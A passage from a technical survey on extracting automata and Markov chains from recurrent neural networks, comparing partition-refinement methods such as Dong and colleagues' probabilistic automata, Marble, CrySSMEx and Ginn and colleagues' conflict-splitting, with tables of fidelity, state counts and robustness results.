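Kolen accepts that the objection matters less to an engineer who only wants a finite-state machine and will discard the network. Omlin and Giles wanted such a machine when they recommended the smallest number of intervals that fits the training data. Comparing their automata with the networks shows how the best resolution depends on the purpose. The table gives the average error of both on random strings of 1,000 symbols. It covers automata that were extracted with 2 to 10 intervals per neuron and classified every training string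 correctly.

| Training strings | Networks | Coarsest such automata | Finer such automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 0.02% | 4.4% |
| 700 | 7.7% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 12.4% | 24.9% |

The coarsest automata made far fewer errors than the networks, while the finer ones made about the same number. The finer automata may therefore have copied the networks more faithfully, although similar error rates do not prove it.

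### Casey's theorem

In some networks, the states reflect the network's own structure as well as the measurement. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that if a network robustly performs a DFA's computation, the hidden states corresponding to different states of the smallest DFA lie in separate closed regions, each with nonzero volume. If the network starts anywhere in a region, it gives the same outputs as the DFA started in the corresponding state.

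"Robustly" means that the network still works when noise disturbs its hidden states. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a computer's rounding errors. They also explain that, by the theorem, a finite number of equal boxes can always cover the regions without putting parts of two regions in the same box. The grid method of Giles and colleagues therefore succeeds once the resolution is fine enough.

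This answers Kolen's objection for these networks. Hidden states may still spread apart inside a region, but this never changes the output. The regions also give an exact Markov chain if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The current region and the next symbol determine the next region, so the probability of moving from region i to region j is the total probability of the symbols that lead from i to j.

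However, transitions between the boxes of a grid are not guaranteed to be deterministic. One region can contain many boxes, and the same symbol can send hidden states from one box to several boxes in the next region. A sufficiently fine grid may therefore look nondeterministic until the analyst merges boxes with the same future outputs.

### What the theorem leaves uncovered

A network can answer its training data correctly without having learned the language robustly. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained a two-neuron network on each of the seven Tomita data sets. They laid lattices of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points over the hidden states and merged points that no input string could distinguish. As the lattice gets finer, the number of remaining states should settle if the network computes a DFA and keep growing if it does not.

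| Network | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 | Smallest DFA for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, once it had learned its data | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, once it had learned its data | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks were apparently not computing a DFA when they first classified all their training strings correctly. Networks 4 and 6 began computing one with more training, but the other three still were not after 10,000 passes through the data. The change can be sudden. Network 4 went from 2,564 states to four in a single pass, while its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004.

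Blair and Pollack test whether the merged model stays the same at a finer resolution, which is a better check for real determinism than counting successors. They also prove that if their exact refinement procedure produces a deterministic automaton, that automaton models the network exactly and further refinement leaves it unchanged. The lattice version is only an approximation, and they do not claim that it is efficient for large networks. DeepSpeech's growing number of states is not a failure of this test, since Du and colleagues never merged equivalent boxes.

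Some networks learn tasks that no DFA can perform. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. A finite model can approximate such a network on strings up to some maximum length, but it generally needs more states as that maximum increases.

The type of noise assumed also matters. *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) repairs a faulty proof of the related claim that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. But *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* (Maass and Sontag) proves that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognise many regular languages. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it can occasionally push a hidden state out of any bounded region. Small rounding errors cannot do this if the regions are far enough apart.

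Training can make a network's states less dependent on the grid. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes earlier work in which noise in the activation function and regularisation together made the neurons almost binary. The hidden states then formed clusters without any explicit partition. Like Ginn and colleagues' penalty, this method requires control over training.

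Casey's theorem gives little direct support to the DeepSpeech chains. It applies to a finite set of input symbols, while speech inputs are real numbers, and there is no known DFA for transcribing speech. The guarantee about boxes applies to a grid over the full hidden state, but Du and colleagues kept at most six of 4,096 components, so their grid cannot separate regions that differ only in the dropped components.

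## Refining the partition until the model meets a target

The best granularity depends on the task, so a program can choose it using a target based on that task. The program starts with a coarse partition, builds a model, and checks it, then refines the partition and repeats until the model meets the target. Researchers have used three targets: a minimum fidelity, a maximum error in estimating the robustness of the network's outputs, and determinism.

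### Adding clusters until the fidelity is high enough

Dong and colleagues let the user request a fidelity, such as 90%. Their program then follows these steps:

1. Run k-means on the recorded hidden states with K = 2 clusters.
2. Replace every training trace with its sequence of clusters, followed by the label.
3. Learn a probabilistic automaton from these sequences.
4. Return the automaton if its fidelity reaches the target. Otherwise add one cluster and start again, unless time has run out.

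The third step uses AAlergia, an existing algorithm for learning probabilistic automata. It first arranges the sequences in a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of the recorded sequences. Each node n stores F(n), the number of sequences with that beginning. In the earlier example with 100 sequences, 80 begin with a. Of these, 50 continue with a and 30 with b, so the node "a" leads to "a, a" with probability 0.625 and to "a, b" with probability 0.375.

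The tree reproduces the recorded sequences exactly, but it has no loops and cannot describe new sequences. AAlergia therefore works outwards from the root and compares each node with those it has already kept. If the node is compatible with a kept node, the algorithm merges them and adds their counts. Otherwise it keeps the node as a separate state.

Two nodes n and n′ are compatible if they end in the same cluster and, for every continuation π,

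|P(π from n) − P(π from n′)| < √(6ε ln F(n) / F(n)) + √(6ε ln F(n′) / F(n′)).

The right-hand side allows for sampling error, and a larger ε permits more merging. For the nodes "a, b" and "b", with 30 and 20 sequences, the probabilities of continuing with b are 0 and 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.18, so the nodes stay separate. Cluster b then becomes two states of the automaton, which can distinguish traces by how they reached the cluster, unlike a plain chain of clusters.

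Dong and colleagues set ε to 64, which makes the right-hand side 14.2 in this example. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the nodes merge regardless of their futures. Any node seen between 2 and about 3,000 times passes the test automatically for the same reason. A node seen only once adds nothing to the right-hand side, because ln 1 = 0, and its single recorded continuation has probability 1. When it is compared with a node seen 10,000 times, the right-hand side is only 0.59, so the two stay separate if that continuation is rare from the second node. As printed, the test can therefore separate two nodes because of a single observation, even though it merges nodes with hundreds of observations however much they differ.

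### Fidelity and size

The table compares the average fidelity of these automata with that of DFAs built by majority vote.

| Data | Probabilistic automaton | Majority-vote DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 89% | 64% |
| IMDb film reviews | 96% | 62% |

Majority voting can probably do better than the 64% for the Tomita grammars, since Merrill and Tsilivis used it to recover the first six. The advantage is more credible on film reviews, where Hou and Zhou's majority-vote automata reached fidelities of only 72% to 75%.

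More clusters do not always produce a larger automaton. The next table gives the number of states for GRU networks. The second column shows the size if every cluster became exactly one state, plus a start state and two label states.

| Clusters | One state per cluster | Tomita | Parentheses | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 46 |
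| 6 | 9 | 13 | 26 | 18 | 46 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 567 |
| 10 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 48 | 1,505 |

On balanced parentheses, the automaton grows to 26 states with six clusters, then shrinks to 13 with ten, exactly one state per cluster. When a cluster mixes different kinds of hidden state, several automaton states may be needed to distinguish its histories. Finer clusters can separate those hidden states directly.

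On IMDb, the number of states instead rises from 5 to 1,505. Dong and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm failed to find a concise model. Histories seen only once may account for many of the extra states, because more clusters produce more distinct histories. An automaton with 1,505 states, learned from 3,730 reviews, also does little to help a person understand the network.

In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues set a target of 99% and a time limit of 400 seconds. The 20 automata averaged 94.3% on test data, and only three reached 99%. The L* method of Weiss and colleagues reached 99% for 12 of the 16 networks trained on artificial languages. It ran out of time on both sets of film reviews, where it has to treat each word of a large vocabulary as a separate symbol.

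For the IMDb GRU, the fidelity in this experiment was only 85.5%. The stopping rule relies on fidelity rising with the number of clusters, K, but fidelity on IMDb sometimes fell as K grew. A program that cannot reach the target should therefore return the best automaton it has found, which may not be the last one.

### What the fidelity score leaves out

The automaton reads the network's own trace, so when each cluster is a single state, the automaton's prediction depends only on the cluster of the final hidden state. High fidelity then shows that the final hidden states for different labels fall into different clusters, but it does not show whether the transitions are right.

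Dong and colleagues defend using the trace by saying that the automaton is meant to help interpret the network, not to replace it as a predictor. This is a good reason to use the hidden states, and a monitor running alongside the network has access to them anyway. But someone who wants to know how the network changes state as it processes a text needs evidence about those transitions. A simple check would be to measure how much the automaton improves on predicting the label from the last cluster alone.

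The automata helped detect adversarial texts. For each text, Dong and colleagues divided the automaton's probability for the network's label by its probability for the other label. For the nine-word film review, this ratio is 0.8463/0.1537, or about 5.5. A low ratio suggests an attack, because attackers usually change a text just enough to cross the boundary between labels. The table gives the AUROC on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial texts.

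| Clusters | Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 68% | 77% | 70% |
| 4 | 81% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 83% | 82% | 89% | 92% |
| 8 | 85% | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 92% | 92% |

On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, adding clusters improved detection greatly but fidelity only slightly. With two clusters, a trace can end in only two states, so the ratio takes at most two values for each label. That can be enough to choose the right label but not to rank texts by how suspicious they are. A program that stops at the first K with acceptable fidelity may therefore use too few clusters for good detection.

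### Splitting cells until robustness estimates are accurate

A target closer to the intended use avoids this mismatch. In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted to know where a small change to a text could change the network's output. They define the network's robustness at a word as the probability that the output at that word stays the same when a random synonym replaces it. In their example, "that" in "I really like that movie" becomes "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability. Two of the three give the original output, so the robustness is 2/3.

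Measuring robustness for every new text requires running the network many times. Marble instead measures it in advance on training data and stores the results in an MDP whose inputs are groups of synonyms. For each cell and group, the MDP holds the average of the network's output probabilities over the hidden states in the cell. To estimate the robustness at a new word, Marble looks up the stored average.

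The average is accurate only if the hidden states in a cell behave alike. Marble reduces the hidden states to 16, 32 or 64 dimensions with PCA and puts them all in one cell. It then repeats the following steps:

1. For a cell and a synonym group, compute the mean squared distance between the individual output probabilities and their average.
2. If this error exceeds the threshold, use k-means to sort the output probabilities into two clusters.
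3. Fit a boundary between the corresponding hidden states with a support vector machine, a standard classifier.
4. Split the cell along the boundary and rebuild the MDP.

Suppose a cell contains three hidden states whose probabilities for outputs 0 and 1 are (1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3). Their average is (4/9, 5/9). The squared distance from this average is 2/81 for each of the first two states and 8/81 for the third, so the error, which is the mean of these distances, is (2 + 2 + 8)/(3 × 81) = 4/81. If the threshold is 1/27, or 3/81, the program splits the cell. K-means puts the first two states in one cluster and the third in the other, so the error in both new cells is 0.

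Marble clusters hidden states by the network's behaviour and separates the clusters with a boundary in the hidden-state space, so it can also place new hidden states in a cell. Clustering by behaviour avoids the main weakness of ordinary k-means, which groups hidden states by position alone.

Du and colleagues state a theorem that no split increases the overall error, and argue that the process must end because the number of recorded hidden states is finite. This follows only if every boundary leaves at least one hidden state on each side. If one cluster is much larger than the other, the classifier may put every state on the same side, leaving the partition unchanged.

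The table gives results for LSTMs. The QC data are short texts sorted by topic, and the toxic data are comments that may be abusive. A missed transition is one that occurs in the test data but not in the MDP. The last two columns give results for a version that divides the hidden states at random in step 2.

| Data | Threshold | States | Test error | Missed transitions | States, random | Missed, random |
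|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QC | 0.3 | 1,158 | 0.04 | 45% | 3,149 | 57% |
| QC | 0.6 | 864 | 0.05 | 41% | 2,414 | 56% |
| QC | 1.0 | 447 | 0.07 | 33% | 1,228 | 50% |
| Toxic | 0.3 | 3,577 | 0.01 | 14% | 12,997 | 23% |
| Toxic | 0.6 | 2,083 | 0.01 | 11% | 10,021 | 20% |
| Toxic | 1.0 | 973 | 0.01 | 8% | 4,782 | 17% |
| IMDb | 0.3 | 13,494 | 0.02 | 25% | 67,162 | 50% |
| IMDb | 0.6 | 8,344 | 0.03 | 22% | 53,392 | 47% |
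| IMDb | 1.0 | 3,541 | 0.03 | 17% | 23,510 | 39% |

With two labels, the error as defined in print cannot exceed 0.5, so a threshold of 1.0 would never cause a split. The thresholds must therefore be on a different scale from the printed definition, but comparing them still shows the effect of a stricter or looser target.

Random splitting needed 2.7 to 6.6 times as many states to meet the same threshold, which is good evidence for splitting by behaviour. Marble took longer to run, averaging 2,421 seconds on IMDb compared with 810 for random splitting.

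A stricter target gives more accurate robustness estimates but leaves more transitions out of the model. At the strictest setting on QC, nearly half of the test transitions are missing. The target doesn't penalise this because it applies only to the outputs stored for each cell. The robustness estimates in these experiments don't use the transition probabilities either. A low error therefore doesn't show that the MDP's transitions are accurate or that its cells are lumpable. Du and colleagues define a version of the estimate that would use the transition probabilities to follow the effect over later words, but they leave its study to future work.

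To check the estimates, Du and colleagues attacked the network by replacing one word with a random synonym. The table shows how often this changed the prediction.

| Word replaced | QC | Toxic | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least robust according to Marble | 20.1% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Random | 11.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Most robust according to Marble | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Marble thus finds vulnerable words much better than chance. Marble was also compared with POPQORN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on the change needed to alter an output. On QC, attacks on the word that POPQORN ranked least robust succeeded 14.9% of the time. POPQORN took 52.8 minutes per text, compared with 0.03 seconds for Marble. The comparison covers only the 42 texts that POPQORN completed within 12 hours.

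Stricter thresholds did not reliably make the attacks more successful. With 16 dimensions, loosening the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 raised the success rate of attacks on the least robust word from 20.2% to 22.7% on QC and from 7.3% to 10.2% on toxic comments. With 32 dimensions, the looser threshold lowered the success rate on QC but raised it on toxic comments. For toxic comments, an analyst could have used the smaller model that the looser threshold produces and found more of the weak points.

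### Splitting and merging until the model is deterministic

The third target, which does not depend on how the model will be used, is that each recorded combination of cell and input symbol has one output and one successor. Jacobsson's *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006) presents CrySSMEx, a program that refines the partition until it meets this target.

CrySSMEx also starts with a single cell. If a cell gives different outputs for the same symbol, the program picks the symbol with the most uncertain output and labels the hidden states by the outputs they gave. It computes the average hidden state for each label and divides the cell by grouping each state with its nearest average. If a piece still contains states with different labels, the program divides it again, then joins the pieces that have the same label. Once the outputs are certain, it labels the states by the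 next cell instead.

After each round of splitting, the program merges cells if no recorded continuation distinguishes them. Merging can produce a cell made of regions far from each other, which k-means never does.

The cycle through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 shows how this works. Suppose the output is 1 in state 3 and 0 in the others. The version of CrySSMEx for outputs that depend on the current state then proceeds as follows:

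| Round | Cells | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {0, 1, 2, 3} | The output can be 0 or 1 |
| 1 | {0, 1, 2}, {3} | The first cell can lead to itself or to {3} |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | The first cell can lead to itself or to {2} |
| 3 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | None, because every cell has one successor |

With a fidelity target, refinement would have stopped after the first round if the model had access to the network's hidden states, because the two cells already determine the output. But the four-cell chain gets the waiting times right, unlike the two-cell chain. A deterministic partition gives an exact Markov chain, as Casey's regions do, if the inputs are independent and the determinism holds beyond the recorded data.

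Missing data complicate the merging. Suppose symbol a gives output 0 from cell 1 and output 1 from cell 3, and the recordings contain no example of symbol a from cell 2. Cell 2 is then consistent with cells 1 and 3, although those two contradict each other. Jacobsson merges only cells that are consistent with exactly the same set of cells, so these three stay separate. In later experiments, Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three in such cases. This worked on their data, but they warn that a single cell with no recorded successors could make the program merge everything back into one cell.

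Jacobsson tested CrySSMEx on 100 networks, each with two hidden neurons, that had learned to process strings of n a's followed by n b's. For n from 1 to 10, CrySSMEx extracted an 11-state deterministic machine from every network in nine or ten rounds. An equal-width grid usually needed at least 40 × 40 boxes to reproduce the same behaviour and gave 25 to 70 states.

A larger test used an untrained network with 1,000 hidden neurons and small random weights. The output recorded only whether the activation of one neuron rose, fell or stayed the same. CrySSMEx needed six rounds and 19 states. This shows that CrySSMEx can handle high-dimensional hidden states, but the task was easy because the effect of earlier inputs fades quickly in a network with small weights.

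### When the splitting does not end

Jacobsson found several situations in which CrySSMEx fails to finish in a reasonable time:

- With only ten strings of each length, the program could enter a loop in which merging undid the previous split. Skipping the merge ended the loop but left more than 11 states.
- With strings longer than those with n = 10, some networks made errors that depended on the distant past, and the number of states kept growing.
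- In the large untrained network, bigger random weights could also make the number of states grow without an apparent limit.
- In a chaotic system, no finite partition is deterministic, for the reason that Kolen gave.

For the chaotic case, Jacobsson used the rule s(t+1) = a · s(t) · (1 − s(t)), where the output shows whether s rises or falls. When a = 3.5, the system repeats a cycle and two states are enough. For chaotic systems with a between 3.7 and 4, the number of states grew exponentially from round to round. At a = 4, the program ran out of memory at round 15. Later models correctly predicted longer runs of outputs before the first mistake, but the number of states per correct prediction also grew exponentially.

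On any finite set of recordings, CrySSMEx could in principle reach determinism by giving every distinct hidden state its own cell, but this would be the false determinism that very fine grids produce. Jacobsson and colleagues came close to this problem in 2007 when they applied CrySSMEx to a network trained to predict words. It finished after 38 rounds, but the machine it extracted was hard to read, and many of the machine's states were based on little data. The researchers note that CrySSMEx ignores how often a transition occurs, so a single observation can cause a split.

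Every round of refinement produces a probabilistic machine, and Jacobsson suggests stopping when further rounds bring too little improvement. An analyst who wants a Markov chain may find these intermediate machines more useful than the deterministic one at the end.

### Starting fine and merging

A program can also start with many states and merge similar ones, as Merrill and Tsilivis do with a prefix tree of input strings. Their program merges states whose hidden vectors are close together. AAlergia also merges the nodes of a tree, but it compares the continuations recorded after each node. Merrill and Tsilivis's program stops when no remaining pair of states is within a distance threshold κ, which the user sets instead of a fidelity or a number of clusters.

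They also derive a safe value for κ. Suppose every hidden vector, scaled to length 1, lies within a distance e of its saturated version, in which each of the d neurons is fully on or off. Two hidden states with a cosine distance of at most κ then have the same saturated version if

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − e).

For 100 neurons and perfect saturation, κ must be below 0.02. With e = 0.05, κ must be below 0.005, and with e = 0.1 or more the result gives no guarantee. The usual κ of 0.01 is safe only if e is below about 0.03.

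The method needs little data on simple languages. About 25 strings were enough to recover the fifth Tomita grammar. With 300 strings, it found the exact automaton for the seventh grammar in three of five runs.

Stopping too early causes different errors in the two directions. A partition that is too coarse still assigns a state to every input, but it groups together hidden states that behave differently. A tree with too few merges has no path for most new strings and rejects them. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for lattice automata. If the automaton accepts sequences that the network rejects, this suggests that the abstraction is too coarse, while rejecting sequences that the network accepts may result from too few recorded traces. An analyst who counts the two kinds of error separately can tell whether to refine the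 model or record more traces.

Starting with a fine partition also takes more memory. A tree for 3,730 reviews of up to 50 words can have as many as 186,500 nodes, which gives about 17 billion pairs to compare. CrySSMEx and Marble start with one cell and add more only where the recordings require them.

### Ignoring rare conflicts

In January 2026, Ginn and colleagues combined clustering with a splitting rule that addresses CrySSMEx's sensitivity to single observations. Their program starts with k-means and checks each state for conflicts, where the same symbol leads to different successors or outputs. It splits the state only if at least two of the conflicting transitions occur more often than a set threshold. If only one does, the program deletes the others. To split a state, it uses a support vector machine or logistic regression to separate the hidden states behind the conflict. Because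 a split can create new conflicts in states that lead to the one just split, the program checks those states again.

The result is deterministic, but the user decides how much evidence a split requires. Deleting rare transitions is reasonable for a transducer, which should give one output for each input. In a Markov chain, however, deleting them could remove the rare events that a monitor or model checker should find, so an analyst should keep the counts and use the threshold only to decide where to split.

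Their comparison with OSTIA, an older algorithm that learns a transducer without a neural network, shows that a target based only on the training data is risky. OSTIA builds a prefix tree from pairs of input and output strings and merges states as long as the result stays deterministic and agrees with every training example. Its transducers are therefore always right on the training data, but on new words they were much less accurate than those extracted from networks in 21 of 22 languages. In Tajik, OSTIA's accuracy was 0%, compared with 93.8% for the extracted transducer. The exception was Swahili, where OSTIA reached 56.9% and the extracted transducer 52.6%.

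The hidden states may not explain all of the difference, since Ginn and colleagues also used the network to label artificial strings and tuned their method on separate data. But the comparison shows that a deterministic model with no errors on its training data can still fail almost completely on new inputs. Whether the target is fidelity, robustness or determinism, it should therefore be measured on traces that were not used to build the model, and refinement should stop when the result on those traces no longer improves.
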